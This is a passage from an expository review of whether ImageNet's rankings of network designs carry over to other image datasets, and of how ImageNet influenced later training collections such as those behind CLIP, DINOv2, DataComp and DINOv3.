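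To check whether its procedure was the cause, the team also applied it to CIFAR-10, one of the 12 web datasets, and found the strong correlation that the earlier study had reported. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a short class list does not explain the missing gains either. The training sets were about as large as those in the earlier study. Network size was no better a predictor than ImageNet accuracy.

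Training methods carried over as unevenly as network designs did. Fang and colleagues compared RandAugment and AugMix, two ways of altering training images, on the wildlife and retinal tasks. Both raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, but only pretraining with RandAugment also helped on the two tasks.

### A dataset made to be unlike ImageNet

ImageNet might have favoured some network designs over others that would have performed best on different images. To test this in *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible.

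ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each. Its pictures come from LAION-5B, which contains more than five billion web images with captions. The researchers began with the WordNet nouns that appear in the captions, removed those that match an ImageNet class, and dropped classes with too few pictures or possibly offensive content. To choose pictures for a class, they used a language model trained only on text to compare captions with the class's WordNet definition. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. The classes are deliberately arbitrary and, unlike ImageNet's, don't include a large group of dog breeds.

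A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97.0% of the time. The image-size effect found in a similar test on web collections may have made this easier, but the two datasets differ in classes, sources and selection regardless of this result.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from random weights. The designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. From best to worst, that order was EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, the transformer ViT-B/16, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet-161, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet.

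The researchers knew what order to expect, which could have influenced the experiment, since they could have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they gave every design the same number of attempts and tuned the same few settings for each. They widened the search only if some network failed to train at all.

The relative gains matched as well. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so on both datasets the best network was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. When the researchers divided each network's accuracy by AlexNet's and compared the two datasets, they found a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

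Wrong labels alone could produce this pattern. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a network that recognizes a share a of the pictures will match the recorded label about

(1 − e) × a

of the time. Every network's score shrinks by the same factor, so the order and the ratios survive. With e = 0.3, scores of 85% and 57% become 59.5% and 39.9%, close to the real figures. The value of 0.3 is an assumption chosen to fit, and noisy labels also interfere with training, so this shows only that a much noisier test can preserve a ranking. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves conclude that a benchmark for designs may not need clean labels, and that ImageNet may have been special only in its size and diversity.

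The experiment did not remove all of ImageNet's influence. The researchers began with the training settings that had worked best on ImageNet, and they chose designs that became famous for their ImageNet results. This excluded any design that failed on ImageNet but would have excelled on ImageNot. The matching order shows that the chosen designs would still have ranked the same against one another, but other designs might have beaten them all.

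### How both findings can be true

ImageNot supports ImageNet's ranking of networks, but the six practical tasks give it little support. The choice of networks explains a small part of this difference. Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that were notable advances, and large differences in accuracy are more likely than small ones to persist on a new dataset. But all nine of their networks except AlexNet score above 70% on ImageNet, the range in which the trend faded on the practical tasks.

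The amount of training data probably matters more. ImageNot has a million training images, whereas the retinal task has 2,930. When Kornblith and colleagues trained networks from random weights, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy well only on the larger datasets. Fang and colleagues also cite Tuggener and colleagues (2021), who compared 500 convolutional designs on another group of datasets, several of them not from the web. Accuracy on those datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy when the networks were trained from random weights, and better when they were fine-tuned.

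Data size can't explain everything, because fine-tuned networks kept their ranking on web datasets about as small as the practical ones. The source of the pictures is a likely reason for the rest. ImageNot's classes are new, but people still chose its pictures for web pages, usually with a subject that a caption could name. What helps a network with ImageNet's photographs may also help with these. Retinal photographs, by contrast, look much alike, and the grade can depend on tiny spots of damage. A network that shrinks the picture too much will lose those spots, whatever its design.

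Under the earlier model, ImageNot would change how difficult the pictures are, while the practical tasks call for partly different skills. Fang and colleagues measured the distance between datasets by comparing the statistics of their features, and found that the practical datasets were farther from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets. A more direct test would be to train the nine network designs from ImageNot from random weights on a million satellite or microscope images. If their ranking changed, the cause would be the source of the pictures rather than a shortage of training data.

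### When the learned weights help

Two datasets can rank network designs similarly yet produce weights that are not equally useful. ImageNet and ImageNot were nearly interchangeable as benchmarks, but weights learned on ImageNet worked better for CIFAR-10, especially when Salaudeen and Hardt froze the features and retrained only the last layer. They suspect that noise in ImageNot's labels contributed to the gap. The comparison also favours ImageNet because CIFAR-10's classes include dogs, cats, birds and cars, which ImageNet covers in detail and ImageNot had to avoid.

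Kornblith and colleagues found that starting from ImageNet weights beat starting from random ones in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but sometimes by very little. Their best network reached 93.3% on car models with ImageNet weights and 92.7% without, and 89.0% and 88.8% on aircraft models. ImageNet has 12,455 training pictures of cars, more than the 8,144 in the car dataset, but sorts them into only ten broad classes such as "sports car", whereas the task has 196 models. The small gain on cars would be expected if training on broad classes teaches finer distinctions only weakly.

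Pretraining also saves time. Networks that started with random weights needed, on average, about 17 times as many training steps as pretrained ones to get most of the way to their final accuracy. Pretraining improves accuracy most when there are few training pictures, but on the dataset of aircraft models this advantage had disappeared with only 16 pictures per class.

To find out where pretraining helps, Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, pretrained networks on four datasets: ImageNet, Places365, iNaturalist and a set of North American birds. They transferred each to 12 tasks, which included one set of aerial images and the retinal photographs. They measured the benefit of pretraining as

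relative gain = (accuracy with pretrained weights − accuracy with random weights) / (accuracy with pretrained weights).

For the car models above, this is (93.3 − 92.7) / 93.3, or 0.6%.

The team then looked for measures that could predict the gain in advance, including the distance between the source and target pictures, averaged over several ways of calculating it. Targets farther from the source tended to gain less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for ImageNet and 0.70 on average for the four sources. Distance predicted final accuracy poorly, though, because a distant task can be easy.

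A test that needed less computation predicted the relative gain better. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers ran the target's training pictures through the pretrained network and set a fifth of them aside. They classified each picture they had set aside by the labels of the 200 remaining pictures with the most similar features. If the network's features already put pictures of the same class close together, the pretrained weights should be a good starting point. The test's results had a rank correlation with the relative gain of 0.89 for ImageNet, 0.95 for iNaturalist, 0.84 for Places365 and 0.93 for the birds.

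The test works about equally well for all four sources, so the usefulness of ImageNet's weights, like that of any others, seems to depend on whether the features separate the classes of the new task. The test is less reliable for choosing among network designs. When Sorkhei and colleagues compared 11 designs pretrained on ImageNet, the test's correlation with the gain was 0.70 for dog breeds but only 0.08 for the retinal photographs.

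### Weights for medical images

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues questioned the use of ImageNet weights for medical images, which differ greatly from web photographs. Fang and colleagues list that study among several in which newer networks with better ImageNet scores brought limited gains on medical images. Sorkhei and colleagues cite it to support the broader point that a pretrained network can do well on a task even if the pretraining contributed nothing.

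The link between distance and gain suggests a small benefit for most medical images. But only one of the 12 tasks behind that link used a medical dataset, so it is weak evidence about X-rays or tissue slides in particular.

Pretraining on a larger and more varied collection than ImageNet might help more. Fang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning versions of CLIP. The largest did better than the ImageNet networks on four of the six practical tasks, and a version of it that took larger images did better on all six. To separate the effect of the data from that of the network design, they also compared CLIP and ImageNet weights in networks of the same type. CLIP's weights helped with wildlife, proteins and cassava leaves, but they do not report the same benefit for retinas, melanoma or satellite images.

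CLIP's data therefore helped with microscope images but apparently not with two kinds of diagnostic photograph, so "medical images" may be too broad a category for a general rule. The best results on retinas came from teams that added retinal photographs. The winning entry added 88,702, but it also used larger pictures, a different loss and several networks, so the extra photographs may explain only part of its success.

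### What a ranking supports

Philosophers of science have proposed a way to decide how much one may conclude from such results. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to intelligence tests. A test score by itself supports no conclusion about a person's general ability. That takes further assumptions, and psychologists have a procedure for stating and checking them. Applied to a set of networks F, the scheme is

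M(F) ∧ A → I,

which means that the measured scores M(F), together with the assumptions A, imply the conclusion I. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the researcher has to narrow the conclusion.

Concluding that progress on ImageNet is progress in image classification takes three steps. The first, generalization, extends results from the test pictures to others of the same kind. It requires a large, random test set that is independent of the networks. Years of tuning broke that independence, but results on the rebuilt test set suggest the harm was limited. The second step, extrapolation, extends results from ImageNet to other datasets, and requires scores to stay similar there. The third, conceptualization, extends results from datasets to the task itself, and requires the pictures, classes and scoring rule to represent that task well.

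Freiesleben and Zezulka find a weakness in the top-5 scoring rule. A program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A program that answers with two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting on a street.

They conclude that absolute accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, but that rankings carry over well enough to track progress in the field. Their evidence that rankings carry over comes from Kornblith and colleagues, LAIONet and ImageNot, all of which use pictures from the web. They do not discuss the six practical tasks, which are the strongest evidence against that claim. Their own procedure, applied to those tasks, supports a narrower conclusion. ImageNet's ranking is a reasonable guide to how designs will compare on other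 large collections of web photographs, but it gives little reason to prefer one good network to another for specialised images.

Choosing a network for use takes a further step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call a decision inference. The rule for choosing must account for the good and bad consequences of acting on the network's answers, treat groups of people fairly, and avoid harmful side effects. A clinic could test several networks on its own retinal photographs and find the one that agrees with the doctors most often, but that network would still be the wrong choice if it missed more of the severe cases than the others did, or if it worked badly with the camera in a rural branch.

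## How the benchmark steered research and later training sets

ImageNet may also have influenced networks that never trained on it, by affecting which methods researchers used and which pictures they chose for new training sets. The evidence comes from publication records, histories of the field, and papers that document newer training sets.

### How concentrated research became

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far machine-learning research relies on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to datasets, and grouped papers from 2015 to 2020 by task. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

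G = Σ |x(i) − x(j)| / (2n²m), with the sum running over all pairs i and j,

where x(i) is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and m is the average use per dataset. They multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The corrected value is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

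Vision researchers also rely heavily on datasets made for other tasks. In the median vision task, these borrowed datasets accounted for 71.9% of use, compared with 27.4% in the median language task. Researchers borrowed them even though about half of the datasets in the median vision task had been created specifically for it. ImageNet, a typical example, was designed for recognizing and locating objects, but researchers now regularly use it to test programs that generate images.

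These figures cover datasets in general and do not give ImageNet's share. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) lists seven of the best earlier self-supervised networks that anyone could download. Five had learned from ImageNet and one from ImageNet-21k, although self-supervised training could have used any photographs. The other had learned from Instagram.

### The case for a shared benchmark

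Concentrating research on shared benchmarks has advantages. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces such benchmarks to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Researchers in those fields adopted public training data, a common task for all competitors, and a referee who scored their programs. They could then check an idea within an hour, whereas before they had updated results about twice a year. In face recognition, few groups had tested their software on the same pictures before a shared programme began in 1993, so nobody could tell whose was better.

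Koch and colleagues add that shared datasets make research cheaper to enter, because a wealthy institution pays once for collection and labelling. A single agreed score also lets researchers compare methods without waiting for peer review or settling disputes about theory.

Every team in the ImageNet competition worked with the same pictures and the same scoring rule, so a team with an unfashionable method could persuade its critics quickly. In 2012, when convolutional networks were out of favour in computer vision, AlexNet was the only deep network entered. Its error was 16.4%, about 10 percentage points below the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

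Competition also gives people a reason to cheat. Raji and colleagues cite a 2015 report that the company Baidu had cheated on ImageNet to inflate claims about its products.

### What the 2012 result changed

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) argues that AlexNet's victory changed how researchers judged methods as well as which method they preferred. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins had much less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size made the difference. In 2010 the ImageNet competition had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes, while PASCAL VOC, then better established, had 19,737 images in 20 classes.

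Dotan and Milli's argument depends on methods improving at different rates as data grows. One method may be better with a thousand pictures and another with a million, so the amount of data in a test can determine which does better. Deep networks usually need a great deal of data and computing power. After 2012, researchers increasingly compared methods under those conditions, which favoured deep networks and encouraged further investment in them. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. They object that judging methods by accuracy alone leaves out drawbacks such as energy use, loss of privacy, and an advantage for rich companies.

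Transfer learning weakens the contrast between large and small datasets, because people with little data can still use a method that needs a huge dataset only once. But they then depend on whoever built the large dataset, which is close to Dotan and Milli's worry about the concentration of power.

The evidence that ImageNet caused the shift is mainly its timing and participants' recollections. Matthew Zeiler, a winner of the 2013 competition, called the 2012 result the trigger, but he also remembered promising results in speech recognition shortly before it. Researchers had also begun training networks on graphics processors, which made much larger networks practical. Deep learning might have spread without ImageNet, though a little later.

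To settle the question, we would need to know how research would have developed if another benchmark, perhaps PASCAL VOC, had remained the standard. ImageNot is the nearest substitute for that evidence, but it compared designs that had already become famous through ImageNet.

### Whether one dataset can stand for vision

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, later recalled thinking that a program that did really well on ImageNet could solve image recognition. Raji and colleagues reject this kind of inference. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

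They concentrate on construct validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures. A sound test of general vision would need tasks based on some theory of what vision involves. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, which linguists built for another purpose, and from what was practical to collect. The classes have ranged from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", which was on the list in the competition's first year.

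The photographs also overrepresent some countries. Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Shankar and colleagues, who found that 45% of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Another group found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures for words such as "wedding" and "spice". Adding images would reduce some of these gaps, but Raji and colleagues argue that no finite collection could be neutral or complete. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, practical tasks and studying programs' errors more closely.

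This is a strong argument against treating an ImageNet score as a measure of visual ability. It is a weaker argument against using ImageNet to rank network designs, because an arbitrary set of classes can still produce a ranking that holds elsewhere. The ranking held on ImageNot, whose classes are also arbitrary. But it mostly failed to predict results on the six practical tasks, which is the kind of failure Raji and colleagues warn about.

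### CLIP's search terms

CLIP learned from captions instead of a fixed class list, but its makers also drew on WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how they collected 400 million images with accompanying text by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. The query list began with every word that appears at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They then added common word pairs, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles and, finally, every WordNet synset that was still missing.

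Since every ImageNet class is a WordNet synset, CLIP's list of search queries should cover all 1,000 classes, but they make up only a tiny part of it. At one query per breed, the 120 dog breeds account for 0.024% of the queries, compared with 12% of ImageNet's classes. Radford and colleagues also kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query, so the breed queries could have supplied at most 0.6% of the data. CLIP therefore inherited WordNet's vocabulary but not ImageNet's emphasis on dogs. The searches used text alone, so they did not favour pictures that looked like ImageNet's.

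ImageNet influenced how Radford and colleagues chose a training method for CLIP, which can classify pictures without further training by comparing each picture with the names of the possible classes. They compared training methods by the accuracy of this "zero-shot" classification on ImageNet. A network that predicted the exact words of each caption learned to recognize ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than one that predicted the words in any order. Matching whole captions to images was four times as efficient as predicting the words in any order, so they used it for CLIP.

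A method chosen this way may also be the best for other purposes, but the comparison did not test that. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked results on full validation sets while developing CLIP, and that their main collection of 27 test datasets was "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development.

### DINOv2's retrieved pictures

DINOv2 used no labels or captions, yet ImageNet shaped its training data much more directly. Oquab and colleagues wanted a large collection of better quality than random web images. They started with several curated datasets, including ImageNet, ImageNet-21k, a set of landmark images and some collections of closely related classes. They also gathered 1.2 billion web images to search.

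A self-supervised network, itself trained on ImageNet-21k, turned every image into an embedding. For each picture in a large curated dataset, the team typically retrieved the four web images with the most similar embeddings. For small datasets, it grouped the web images into clusters and sampled from those that matched the curated pictures. About 112 million of the final collection's 142 million images (79%) came from ImageNet, ImageNet-21k, or the searches based on them.

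DINOv2 thus learned from images that resembled ImageNet's in both subject and appearance, as judged by a network trained on ImageNet-21k. Comparing other networks with DINOv2 can help show what a network learns without class labels, but a dog feature in DINOv2 is weak evidence that such features arise without ImageNet's photographs.

Oquab and colleagues tested the effect of this selection by training the same network design on four collections for the same number of steps. The first three columns of the table give accuracy, and the last gives a score for outlining the objects and surfaces in a scene.

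| Training images | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 | Scene outlines (ADE20k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 85.9 | 81.1 | 67.0 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet-21k without ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 85.3 | 80.1 | 66.5 | 46.2 |
| 142 million random web images | 83.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 48.5 |
| The retrieved collection | 85.8 | 82.3 | 67.6 | 47.7 |

Selecting images raised accuracy on iNaturalist's plants and animals by 14.3 points over random web images. The gain was 2.5 points on ImageNet and almost zero on scenes, and the random images were slightly better for outlining. Oquab and colleagues point out that they had not used iNaturalist or Places to select images, and conclude that curated data also helps in new domains. But ImageNet-21k is related to iNaturalist, since seven of the 12 branches of WordNet that its makers covered first are living things or parts of them, such as birds,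 fish and flowers. The gains were mainly on subjects that ImageNet-21k covers well.

In the second row, removing all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the training images lowered the score on ImageNet itself by only 0.6 points. The network apparently learned most of what it needed from related classes in the larger collection.

ImageNet accuracy also guided DINOv2's training method. Oquab and colleagues built it from an earlier method, iBOT, adding changes one at a time and measuring how well the features classified ImageNet's validation pictures. They note that developers of most self-supervised methods had used this accuracy as a "debugging signal", so they also reported results on Beyer's corrected labels and Recht's new test pictures. DINOv2 beat iBOT, the best of the earlier self-supervised networks, by 4.2 points on the original labels, 2.1 on the corrected labels and 6.0 on the new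 pictures. The larger lead on new pictures makes it unlikely that DINOv2 did better only because of tuning to the original validation set.

### Filters tested in DataComp

CLIP and DINOv2 each involved many choices at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of using training data that resembles ImageNet. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reversed the usual benchmark by fixing the network and training procedure and having researchers compete on the data. It supplied 12.8 billion captioned web images, along with smaller samples for experiments that needed less computing power, and tested each trained network on 38 tasks.

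Two of DataComp's own filters used ImageNet. One kept images whose English captions contained the name of an ImageNet class. The other grouped the images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image, and kept only the images in those clusters. A third filter didn't use ImageNet and kept the 30% of images that best matched their captions, according to CLIP.

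The table shows results for a sample of 1.28 billion images. The 38 tasks include ImageNet and six variants of it, such as sketches of its classes. The last column excludes these seven tasks. Its values are calculated from the published averages, so they may be off by about 0.1.

| Filter | ImageNet (%) | Average of the other 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 44.8 |
| English captions, minimum caption length and image size | 51.6 | 46.3 |
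| Captions that name an ImageNet class | 56.1 | 46.3 |
| Images near ImageNet's pictures | 57.2 | 47.7 |
| Images that match their captions | 57.8 | 53.8 |
| Both of the previous two filters | 63.1 | 54.0 |

Choosing captions by ImageNet's class names raised accuracy on ImageNet by 4.5 points over basic filtering but did not improve average performance on the other tasks. Adding the ImageNet picture filter to the caption-matching filter raised accuracy by 5.3 points on ImageNet but only 0.2 on the other tasks. The benefit was less one-sided with the full 12.8 billion images, where the same addition raised accuracy by 2.8 points on ImageNet and about 1.0 on the other tasks.

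Because the network and training procedure stayed the same, these comparisons support a causal conclusion that the historical record does not. Selecting data for its resemblance to ImageNet improves a network's results on ImageNet more than its results elsewhere. A researcher who saw only the ImageNet results would greatly overestimate how much the filtering had improved the network.

Gadre and colleagues used the combined filter, which favors images similar to ImageNet's, to select the 1.4 billion images in their main dataset, DataComp-1B. Their headline result was also measured on ImageNet, where a network trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for a CLIP network of the same size trained with the same computing power.

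They had some reason to rely on ImageNet accuracy, which correlated at 0.99 with the average result across all the tasks in their experiments. For individual tasks the relation varied widely, and in some cases better ImageNet accuracy went with worse results.

### DINOv3

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, learned from a much larger collection of images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a general-purpose network that needs no labelled data, and credits careful data preparation for part of its success. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that the DINOv3 team started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and built on DINOv2's automatic selection to choose 1.689 billion of them. *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline for ultrasound scans, so the choice of training images now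 affects comparisons in medicine too.

The change of source probably reduced ImageNet's share. The 112 million images that DINOv2 took from ImageNet and from searches based on it would make up less than 7% of a collection this size. But retrieving more neighbours for each ImageNet picture could keep the share high, even if every new image came from Instagram.
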